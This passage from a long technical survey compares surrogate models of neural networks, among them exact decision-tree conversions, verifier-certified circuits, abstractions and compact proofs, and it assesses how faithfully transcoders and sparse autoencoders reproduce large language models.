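| Yes | Yes | 2x₂ |
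| Yes | No | x₂ − x₁ |
| No | Yes | x₁ + x₂ |
| No | No | 0 |

The tree gives the same output as the network for every input, so any property of the outputs that holds for one holds for the other. A reader can also use the tree to answer questions that would each need a separate run of a verifier. For example, the table shows that y is negative exactly where x₂ is negative and x₁ is greater than x₂.

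Converting the network exactly to a tree would also have revealed the spike that barely affected the average fidelity scores. Three of the network's neurons switch on at 0.495, 0.5 and 0.505. Three neurons could have eight combinations of on and off states, but an input above one of these thresholds is also above any lower one, so only four combinations can occur. The tree therefore has four pieces, with slopes of 1, −399, 401 and 1. Solving for where the middle two pieces are negative shows that the network assigns a different class to inputs between about 0.4962 and 0.5037.

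Removing impossible combinations is what makes the method usable. Schlüter illustrates this with a network of two neurons, one feeding the other:

ReLU(3·ReLU(x) + 2).

The outer neuron receives more than 2 if the inner neuron is on and exactly 2 if it is off, so the outer neuron is always on. The tree therefore needs only one test, whether x is positive. If it is, the output is 3x + 2, and otherwise it is 2. In larger networks, the conditions along a path form a list of linear inequalities, and a solver can check quickly whether any input satisfies them all. If none does, the tool deletes the path and everything below it.

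### How large does the tree get?

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) describes an earlier exact conversion of a network into a tree and notes that the tree grows exponentially with the network. The number of cases a verifier may have to check grows exponentially too.

One of Schlüter's examples is a network with 40 hidden neurons that uses six numbers and a person's sex to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without pruning, its tree would have 2⁴⁰ paths, or about a trillion. Schlüter fixed the person's sex and restricted each of the other inputs to within one standard deviation of its average. After pruning, the tree for men had 81,803 nodes and the tree for women had 10,789. Subtracting one tree from the other gave a third, with 808,713 nodes, that identifies every case within these limits where changing only the person's sex changes the prediction. Running the network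 twice on each person in the test set, once as each sex, would find such cases only among those people.

Pruning works much less well for images. If the first hidden layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, every combination in that layer is usually possible unless someone restricts the inputs, so there are none to remove. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a first layer of 100 neurons could have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. Schlüter therefore converted a classifier of clothing photographs only on flat two-dimensional slices of its input space and drew the results as coloured maps. Each map is exact but covers only the images on its slice.

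Even the trees that fit in a computer's memory are hard for people to read. A tree with 81,803 nodes is far too long, and each question concerns a weighted sum of several inputs instead of a single feature such as age. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) extend exact conversion to more kinds of network. They acknowledge that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand, so they use the tree to calculate each input's importance. These scores come from the network's weights, not from a fitted approximation, but they are still a summary, and Monke and colleagues note that "importance" can be defined in more than one way.

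A better conversion algorithm is unlikely to solve the size problem. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. The network can be this compact because the leaves share weights, and writing out the tree loses that compactness. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exact tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, but lists finding and storing all its pieces as a challenge.

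Ordinary verifiers avoid most of this computation and storage, because they stop exploring a branch as soon as their bounds show whether the property holds there, and they usually don't store the tree. Exact conversion makes more sense when someone has many questions about one small network.

Like other surrogates, the tree reproduces only the network's outputs. In the two-neuron example, pruning removes every trace of the outer neuron.

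### Certifying a circuit over a region

Instead of rewriting the whole network, researchers can keep only a circuit, or subset of its components, and hold the other components at fixed values. People usually test a circuit by comparing its outputs with the network's on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a verifier to prove that the circuit f_C stays close to the network f throughout a region Z:

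for every z in Z, ‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ.

To do this, Hadad and colleagues join the two into one network:

1. Make a copy of the network in which the components outside the circuit have constant values, such as zero.
2. Connect the original and the copy to the same input.
3. Ask the verifier whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than δ.

We can try this on the small network by removing h₁, which leaves the circuit ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its output differs from the network's by ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The difference is zero at (1, 1) and at every other point where x₂ is at least x₁, so a test on a few such points would suggest a perfect match. In the box of radius 0.1 around (1, 1), a verifier would find a difference of up to 0.2, at the corner (1.1, 0.9). The circuit's output is at least 1.8 in this box, so the network's output must be positive too. In the box of radius 0.6, the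 difference can reach 1.2 and the circuit's output can be as low as 0.8. The bound then no longer proves the sign of the network's output, although the network is stable there.

To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network, which trivially agrees with itself. It then tries to remove one component after another, and keeps a removal only if the remaining circuit still passes the check. Hadad and colleagues ran the search with two different checks, one on sampled inputs and one with the verifier α,β-CROWN. They produced 100 circuits per dataset with each check, and then measured how many stayed within δ over the whole region:

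| Dataset | Sampling: circuits within δ everywhere | Certified: circuits within δ everywhere | Average number of components (sampling / certified) | Average time (sampling / certified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 50 min |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 17 min |
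| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

The certified circuits' perfect score is expected, because the algorithm never accepts a circuit without a proof. They are only 2 to 26 percent larger on average than the circuits found by sampling, so the certified search didn't have to keep most of the network to obtain its guarantee. The low scores for sampling show that a circuit's match with the network on samples is weak evidence about nearby inputs. Those circuits may still be right on most inputs, because a single input with a difference above δ is enough to fail.

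The choice of constants for the removed components is another weakness. A component may never take the value zero in normal use, and a circuit that works with one constant may fail with another. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, in which the circuit must stay within δ of the network's output for every combination of values that the removed components take on some input in the region. To check this, they give the verifier two separate inputs. The circuit processes the first, the full network processes the second, and the removed components take their values from the second run. In the small network, h₁ takes values from 0 to 0.2 in the box of radius 0.1. With the circuit's input fixed at (1, 1), its output lies between 1.8 and 2, which is within 0.2 of the network's output of 2.

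When Hadad and colleagues set the removed components to zero during the search, 38 to 58 percent of the resulting circuits met this second guarantee, depending on the dataset. When they used average values instead, 33 to 63 percent did. Finding a circuit that provably meets the guarantee took 3 to 90 minutes.

People generally prefer smaller circuits because they are easier to interpret, but a search that removes one component at a time can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components whose outputs are combined with XOR, so two identical values cancel. The first component carries x₂, the second and third both carry x₁, and the fourth carries x₁ XOR x₂. A circuit made of the first three gives the correct answer, x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ at once leaves a correct circuit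 with a single component. The search doesn't stop too early if adding components never breaks a circuit's agreement with the network. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when a circuit must meet both guarantees together, under a technical condition on the activations.

The same example shows that more than one mechanism can be proved faithful to the same network. The second and fourth components also give x₂ when combined, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. This circuit shares no components with the one that uses only the first, yet both match the network on every input and neither has a superfluous part. Méloux and colleagues found many such rival explanations by exhaustive search, and when all of them pass certification, it provides no basis for choosing between them.

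These experiments used small image networks from the verification literature, and the guarantees cover only small regions around particular inputs. After a circuit is certified, someone still has to work out what its remaining neurons or filters do.

### Surrogates that contain the network's behaviour

A surrogate can be used to prove that a network never does something dangerous if the surrogate can do everything the network can do. It doesn't have to match the network closely, because it may also do things the network can't. Such a surrogate is called an abstraction. For each input x, it gives a set of possible outputs f̂(x) that always contains the network's actual output f(x). If none of these sets contains a dangerous output, the network never produces one.

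Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, describe one way to build an abstraction. The method looks for neurons in a layer that have similar ranges of activation, removes them, and gives the next layer an interval that covers everything they could have contributed. For the small network in the box of radius 0.1, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2, so removing it leaves

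ŷ = h₂ − [0, 0.2].

The lowest value this allows is 1.6, as with interval arithmetic, so the network's output is positive throughout the box.

In the box of radius 0.6, the abstraction allows an output of −0.4 at the input (0.4, 0.4). The original network outputs 0.8 on that input, so the counterexample is spurious. Refinement then restores some of the removed neurons and repeats the check. Here, restoring the only removed neuron brings back the original network. In a large network, the proof may succeed while most of the removed neurons are still missing.

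The guarantee works in only one direction. An unsafe abstraction does not show that the network is unsafe, because the abstraction may allow outputs that the network never produces. An abstraction that allowed every possible output, for example, would contain the network's behaviour but could not be used to prove anything about it.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) measured how much time abstraction can save on a related task, finding a set of pixels that is sufficient for a prediction. A set is sufficient if the class stays the same when those pixels keep their values and all the others change by up to a fixed amount. The usual method starts with all the pixels and tries to release them one at a time, calling a verifier for each. Bassan and colleagues make these calls on a reduced network and refine it only when a counterexample is spurious. They prove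 that any set sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original.

This cut the average computing time by 41 percent on MNIST, 36 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent on traffic signs. Each traffic sign still took nearly three hours, down from six and a half. Two popular methods that rely on sampling, Anchors and SIS, are usually much faster on traffic signs, but the sets of pixels they found were often not sufficient. Anchors, the better of the two, found sufficient sets for 25 percent of MNIST images, 3 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 17 percent of traffic signs.

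The reduced networks are no easier to understand than the originals, because the method merges neurons according to their numerical ranges, not what they represent. People end up reading the set of pixels, and the abstraction only makes that set faster to compute.

Abstraction could also make proofs easier to check. Elboher and colleagues propose splitting a proof into two parts, one showing that the abstraction is safe and the other that it contains the original network's behaviour. An independent program could check both parts, which would guard against bugs in the verifier. They expect shorter proofs because the abstract network is smaller, but their 2025 paper reports no implementation or measurements.

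### Surrogates with a certified error bound

An accurate surrogate becomes an abstraction once someone proves a limit ε on its error, because the original's output then always lies within ε of the surrogate's.

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, apply this idea with a neural network as the surrogate. The original is a physical system described by nonlinear differential equations, which are hard to verify directly. They replace the equations f with a ReLU network N, whose pieces are linear and therefore easier to analyse. To obtain a certified error bound, they repeat a cycle of training and checking:

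1. Train N to imitate f on a finite set of sample points.
2. Ask a solver to find any point in the region where N and f differ by more than the permitted error.
3. If the solver finds one, add it and some nearby points to the samples and train again.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, stop.

The solver's check covers every point in the region, so it can't miss a narrow spike as a test set can. Abate and colleagues then allow the surrogate's rate of change to vary by up to ε at every moment. They prove that every path the original system can follow is also a path of this looser system. If no path of the looser system reaches a dangerous state, the original is safe too.

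The same cycle could in principle certify a readable surrogate for a neural network. In step 2, however, the solver would have to analyse the original network together with the surrogate, which is the kind of work people hope to avoid by using a surrogate. The effort might still be worthwhile if the surrogate is needed for many proofs, because a certified error bound can be reused for every property that the surrogate satisfies by a large enough margin. For a single property, verifying the network itself is probably simpler.

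Physical systems are a more favourable case because they often have few variables. Even so, the largest model in the annual competition for verifying nonlinear systems had only seven variables when Abate and colleagues wrote.

### Using an interpretation to shorten a proof

A proof can also use an interpretation without assuming that it is correct. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an interpretation to decide which calculations about the original network they can skip, then assume the worst case for everything the interpretation leaves out.

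Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. The researchers worked out from the weights how the models do this. Each model gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of one, and copies the number that receives the most attention.

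The longest proof of a model's accuracy consists of running it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. A shorter proof uses the model's structure. Gross and colleagues show that if such a model is correct on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on related sequences with four. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than the fourth power.

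Still shorter proofs use the full interpretation. They treat small numbers in the sequence as a group, since the model pays them little attention, and they replace some tables of weights with simpler approximations. Whatever an approximation omits could affect the answer, so the proof assumes that it takes the values that would do the most harm. The results, averaged over the 151 models, show what this costs:

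| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Check only the simple sequences | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Use the full interpretation | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

The models are the same in every row, so the lower guarantees reflect weaker proofs, not worse models.

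The refinement missing from the last row addresses a problem that also affects interval arithmetic. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising the two terms separately is fast, but it may use different values of y in each. If, according to the interpretation, g barely depends on z, the proof can move the average of g over z into the first term, leaving only a small remainder to bound separately. In this case, knowing how the model works doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

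A wrong interpretation weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false. Unlike the conclusions of the proofs about octagons, this one is only about the model's accuracy, so nothing in it can be mistranslated.

Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful interpretations tend to give tighter guarantees. One group of proofs approximates a model's attention table by its single strongest pattern. Even among proofs of equal length, these proofs guaranteed higher accuracy for models whose tables were more completely described by that pattern. In the clearest case, this measure of faithfulness accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in the guarantees (R² = 0.41), so other differences between the models also mattered.

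It is unclear whether the method can work for large models. The attention table is a product of several tables of weights, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each of these separately, the individual errors were small. But to prove a limit on the total error, they had to assume that the errors reinforced each other in the worst possible way. That limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their models had only one layer, so the problem could be much worse in deeper ones. Estimating the typical effect of the errors might avoid the problem, but the result would no longer be a strict proof.

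*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source, and cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. A good explanation should lead to a high guarantee from a short calculation. Sutter and colleagues studied overly flexible alignment maps, which can make almost any algorithm appear to match a network. Such maps might also fail this standard, because a map that does most of the computation itself would probably not shorten the proof.

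### Deploying the readable model instead

Fidelity stops mattering if the readable model is used instead of the neural network. A proof about a decision tree, for example, is then a proof about the system in use.

The best-known case for replacing black-box models with interpretable ones is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin points out that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of previous convictions, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones.

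Schlüter and Nolte (2023) write in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* that no other model can match the performance of neural networks on current machine-learning tasks, so they try to explain the networks instead of replacing them.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different data in mind. For photographs and ordinary text, Schlüter and Nolte have the stronger case, since nobody has built a short decision tree that recognises objects from pixels as well as a neural network does. For tables of named features, which side is right depends on the problem. On the insurance costs that Eshbaugh studied, the neural network clearly outperformed the linear baseline, but a small tree or a short list of rules might have closed some of the gap. The only way to find out is to train both kinds of model on the task and compare them.

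Rudin and colleagues have also developed more readable image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. People can look at the matching parts, but hidden layers still compute the similarity, so a verifier would have to deal with those layers as it would in any other network.

Control problems offer some of the best examples of replacing a network without losing performance. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained neural networks to play simple games and then trained decision trees to imitate them. They proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trees performed as well as the networks. Because the trees are used in place of the networks, they don't need to make the same move as the network in every situation.

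Another option is to keep the network small enough to convert exactly. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) trains a ReLU network to control a system and then converts it into an equivalent decision tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) similarly converts existing controllers. The conversion loses no accuracy, but a network small enough to give a readable tree may not be able to do the job. A network with three hidden neurons gives at most eight formulas, which a person can check one by one, while one with 40 may give tens of thousands.

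These examples work partly because the inputs already have names, such as the position of a ball or the angle of a pole. In practice, a readable rule about stop signs would still need a neural network to detect "red" and "octagonal" in the image, and a proof about the rule alone would not cover that network's mistakes.

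## How faithful are the replacement models built to explain large language models?

Exact conversion and certified circuits have so far worked only on small networks. Researchers who study large language models instead use approximate copies and test how closely these match the originals. A replacement model is a copy of a network in which easier-to-interpret components replace some of the layers. The rest of the network is unchanged, so each new component has to imitate only one step of the computation.

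### How to build a replacement model

The simplest method uses a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations h from a few active features. Researchers run the language model up to that layer, replace h with the reconstruction ĥ, and run the remaining layers. This tests how well the features preserve the information those layers need. It doesn't explain how the model computed h, because the original layers still produce it.

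A transcoder replaces the computation itself. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately with ordinary neurons. A transcoder reads the MLP's input x and predicts its output:

a = ReLU(W x + b), t(x) = V a + c.

The entries of *a* are the features, and training keeps most of them at zero. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to study a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model.

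In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended the idea with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model, using up to 10 million features, and for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using up to 30 million. The transcoders leave the attention parts of the model unchanged.

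### What does the error term do?

When the copy runs on its own, each layer receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it, and the errors build up. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction at every layer and position. If m is the original MLP and x₀ is its input on that prompt, the corrected component is

r(x) = t(x) + [m(x₀) − t(x₀)].

The bracketed expression is the error term, which is constant. At x = x₀ the two transcoder terms cancel and r equals m, so the copy's outputs match the original's exactly on this prompt. The copy also holds the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each of the others) and some scaling factors at their values from the original run.

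If the MLP outputs 5 on the prompt and the transcoder outputs 4.2, the error term is 0.8 and the corrected output is 5. If an experiment then changes the input so that the MLP outputs 6 and the transcoder outputs 4.5, the corrected copy outputs 5.3, because the error term stays at 0.8. A useless transcoder that always outputs 0 would also match the MLP on the original prompt, because its error term would be 5. The exact match therefore doesn't measure how much the features explain.

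A better measure is the share of the influence on the output that people can trace through features back to the words of the prompt. Tracing stops at error terms, because the replacement model doesn't explain where they come from. For one representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", the share was 61 percent with a cross-layer transcoder and 37 percent with a separate transcoder for each layer.

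Error terms sometimes hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the activity at the scrambled words fell into error terms, so they couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves some steps unexplained. When Haiku picked the right year from a multiple-choice list, the analysis showed that it answered "B" because of a feature active after "(B)", but not how it identified B as correct.

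### How closely do the outputs match?

Without error terms, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) for 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. The average reconstruction error was 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

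Other studies report much better agreement on different material. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. That test used 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task, so the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) added transcoder features to a base model to make it imitate a reasoning model derived from it. The adapted model stayed coherent over thousands of tokens, which suggests that small errors need not make a long answer incoherent.

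The share of matching tokens doesn't reflect changes in confidence, so researchers also measure how much the replacement increases the loss. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For autoencoders, people often compare the loss added by the reconstruction with the loss added by setting the layer to zero. If the original loss is 3.0 and it rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros, the reconstruction adds only 4 percent as much loss as the zeros do. That percentage is small mainly because zeroing a layer does so much damage. An increase of 0.2 still means that the correct token typically gets 18 percent less probability.

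A third measure, KL divergence, compares all the next-token probabilities of the two models and is 0 when they are identical. One replacement can have a lower KL divergence than another despite a higher reconstruction error. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only an MLP's most active neurons and trained a linear correction for the result. This reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but it reproduced the model's predictions better. Evidently, some of what a transcoder reconstructs doesn't affect the model's predictions.

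### The same output from a different mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can match a layer's outputs and still compute them differently. The original layer takes the absolute value of each input number separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

The input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) makes up 5 percent of the training data. A transcoder that worked like the layer would need three active features for it. Since training rewards few active features, the transcoder instead learns a single feature that detects this input and outputs the memorised answer.

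The two mechanisms respond differently to a small change in the input. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer's first output rises and the others stay at 1, whereas the memorising feature becomes more active and raises all three outputs. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output. When Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians to the training, the memorising feature disappeared. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where features share neurons.

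Cross-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that, in a small logic network with a known mechanism, cross-layer transcoders replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that still gave the right outputs. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case in their own model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version collapsed this into features at the first layer. The collapsed version is easier to read, but it is unfaithful if the reinforcement happens in the original model.

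Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace in a real model, Gemma 3 4B. In the later layers, the MLP's most active neurons, uncorrected, matched its Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did. Most of the transcoder's match came from what they call neuron features, which read and write in nearly the same directions as one of the MLP's neurons. In late layers of the transcoders they studied, these often made up around half or more of all feature activity. The other features were still useful for some purposes. When the researchers looked for features that respond to specific two-word phrases, they found one in the transcoder for about three-quarters of the phrases, but almost none among the neurons.

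### Random networks and repeated training runs

If an autoencoder's features reflect what a network has learned, an autoencoder trained on a network that has learned nothing should score worse. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained autoencoders on the resulting networks, and had a language model describe the features. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to tell which highlighted words in a passage had actually activated the feature.

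In the larger models, features of random networks scored about as well as features of trained ones. In a control where every word received new random numbers each time it appeared, scores were close to chance. But features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while those of trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Added loss can't be used for this comparison because a random network predicts so badly that there is no performance to preserve.

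Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead and kept the trained model. They held parts of the autoencoder at or near random starting values while the rest learned:

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
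| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Random" is slightly too strong a word for the mildest version, in which each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This let up to 36 percent of the direction's squared length adapt. Even so, learning the directions properly barely improves these scores.

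Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent. So an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well may have found almost all of the true features or fewer than a tenth of them.

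There is no list of a real model's true features, but researchers can at least check whether an autoencoder learns the same features when they retrain it from different random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 percent of features recurred in an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Smaller autoencoders are more consistent. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92 percent of features had a match in a second run when the autoencoder had 512 features, and 55 percent did when it had 32,768.

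The features that recur across runs also seem to matter more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, though most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features weren't pure noise, because together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, though each run divided that region differently.

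Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features recur reliably in transcoders, but their counts are less clear-cut. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 30 percent had a close match in a second training run, and more than three-quarters of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 2 percent had a match, and half of those were not neuron features. Anyone who writes a specification in terms of such features should probably first check that they reappear after retraining.

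### Testing a mechanism in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treat what they find in a replacement model as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in the original model. For example, the replacement model suggested that a "Texas" feature leads Haiku to answer "Austin". When they swapped in features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this check is partly independent of the replacement model. A replacement model with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that do not appear in the original.

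One example is the sum 36 + 59. The replacement model suggested that Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, so only the last digit changed, as expected if the paths are separate. Suppressing "ends in 9" then gave 91. These results don't fit the explanation that Haiku adds the remaining last digit to itself, because 9 + 9 would account for the 8 in 98, but 6 + 6 would give 92 rather than 91.

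They also measured agreement more broadly by removing each feature in turn on 20 prompts and comparing the effect on later features with the influence the copy had assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. In another test, they made the same change in the original and the error-corrected copy and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the shifts was about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. After several more layers, the agreement was much worse.

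These tests somewhat favor the replacement model. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is almost guaranteed to appear, so only the indirect effects test the model's faithfulness. The researchers also usually changed groups of features at once, and chose the layer where the change had the most effect. To alter an answer, they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its usual value, because setting it to zero did too little.

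Results can also depend on which transcoder researchers use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that Haiku plans rhymes. Features for a possible rhyme word are active at the line break before the line that will use it. Injecting a different word there made the line end in that word in 70 percent of 25 poems. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes similar interventions on four small open models with six open transcoders. Intervening at the line break never changed the rhyme, and usually made the injected word the first word of the new line. The interventions raised the injected word's probability only at the end of the prompt, right before the model had to produce the word.

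The size of that effect varied enormously. For one model and one rhyme, intervening with one transcoder multiplied the injected word's probability by 33,860, and with another by 5.4. A large effect may therefore reflect the chosen transcoder and feature as much as the model. Jacopin also copied all the activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme, without using a transcoder, and again found almost no effect. This doesn't refute the result for Haiku, because Haiku is a far larger model and Jacopin selected features by a different method. Hanna and Ameisen, whom Jacopin cites, did find rhyme planning in open models and argue that it emerges with scale.

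### Can an open model explain a closed one?

All these methods need the original model's weights, which many companies keep private. Outside researchers therefore often study an open model and hope the results carry over to the private one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures when they do. Here the surrogate is another full language model that was not built to imitate the target and is no easier to interpret.

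They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. A model's answer to a prompt x is summed up by its log-odds,

ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false),

and the attribution of a sentence is the amount by which ℓ falls when someone deletes that sentence. If ℓ drops from 3 to 1, the attribution is 2. Agreement is the squared correlation r² between the two models' values. The four levels ask for increasingly specific agreement:

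| Level | What has to agree | Access needed | Median r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds | Both models' output probabilities | 0.72 |
| Attribution | Effect of deleting each sentence | Both models' output probabilities | 0.45 |
| Mechanism | Attention to each sentence | Both models' internals | 0.90 |
| | Size of the internal change when a sentence goes | Both models' internals | 0.84 |
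| | Alignment of that change with the true–false direction | Both models' internals | 0.20 |
| Cross-level | Surrogate's attention with the target's attributions | Surrogate's internals, target's probabilities | 0.002 |

Attention agrees almost perfectly between models but does not help predict which sentences drive the target's answer. The other two internal signals, the size of the change and its alignment, predicted this better, with medians of 0.11 and 0.26. Both were well below the 0.45 achieved by deleting sentences from both models' inputs and comparing the outputs. With single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell from 0.45 to 0.17, while agreement on predictions stayed at 0.72.

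The breakdown by correct answer makes it less certain that the models agree on the answers and disagree on the reasons. Part of the 0.72 correlation between predictions arises because most models give high log-odds to true statements and low ones to false statements. Among questions whose answer is "true", the correlation was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. Among those whose answer is "false", it was 0.41 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. When both models were right, attributions agreed better than predictions, but selecting those cases also narrows the range of log-odds and so lowers the correlation between predictions.

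A high correlation between two models' outputs also doesn't guarantee that a proof about one holds for the other. If one model's log-odds were always 5 higher than the other's, r² would be 1, but the models would give opposite answers whenever the lower log-odds were between −5 and 0.

Surrogates work well on some prompts, which is hard to see from the averages. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, the guess was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a simple method based on shared words and 29 percent for chance. On the other prompts, it was right 47 percent of the time. This sign of reliability comes from the surrogate alone, so a researcher can check it without access to the closed model's internals. But measuring fidelity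 requires the target's output probabilities, so the study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide them.

### Is there agreement over a whole region?

A stability proof for any surrogate carries over to the original only if the surrogate's worst-case error over the whole region is small compared with its margin. None of the studies above proves a limit on that error for a continuous set of inputs or activations. The figures for matching tokens, added loss and r² are averages over a sample. The error-corrected copy matches the original exactly, but only on the one prompt it was built for. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They add that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could behave quite differently on other inputs.

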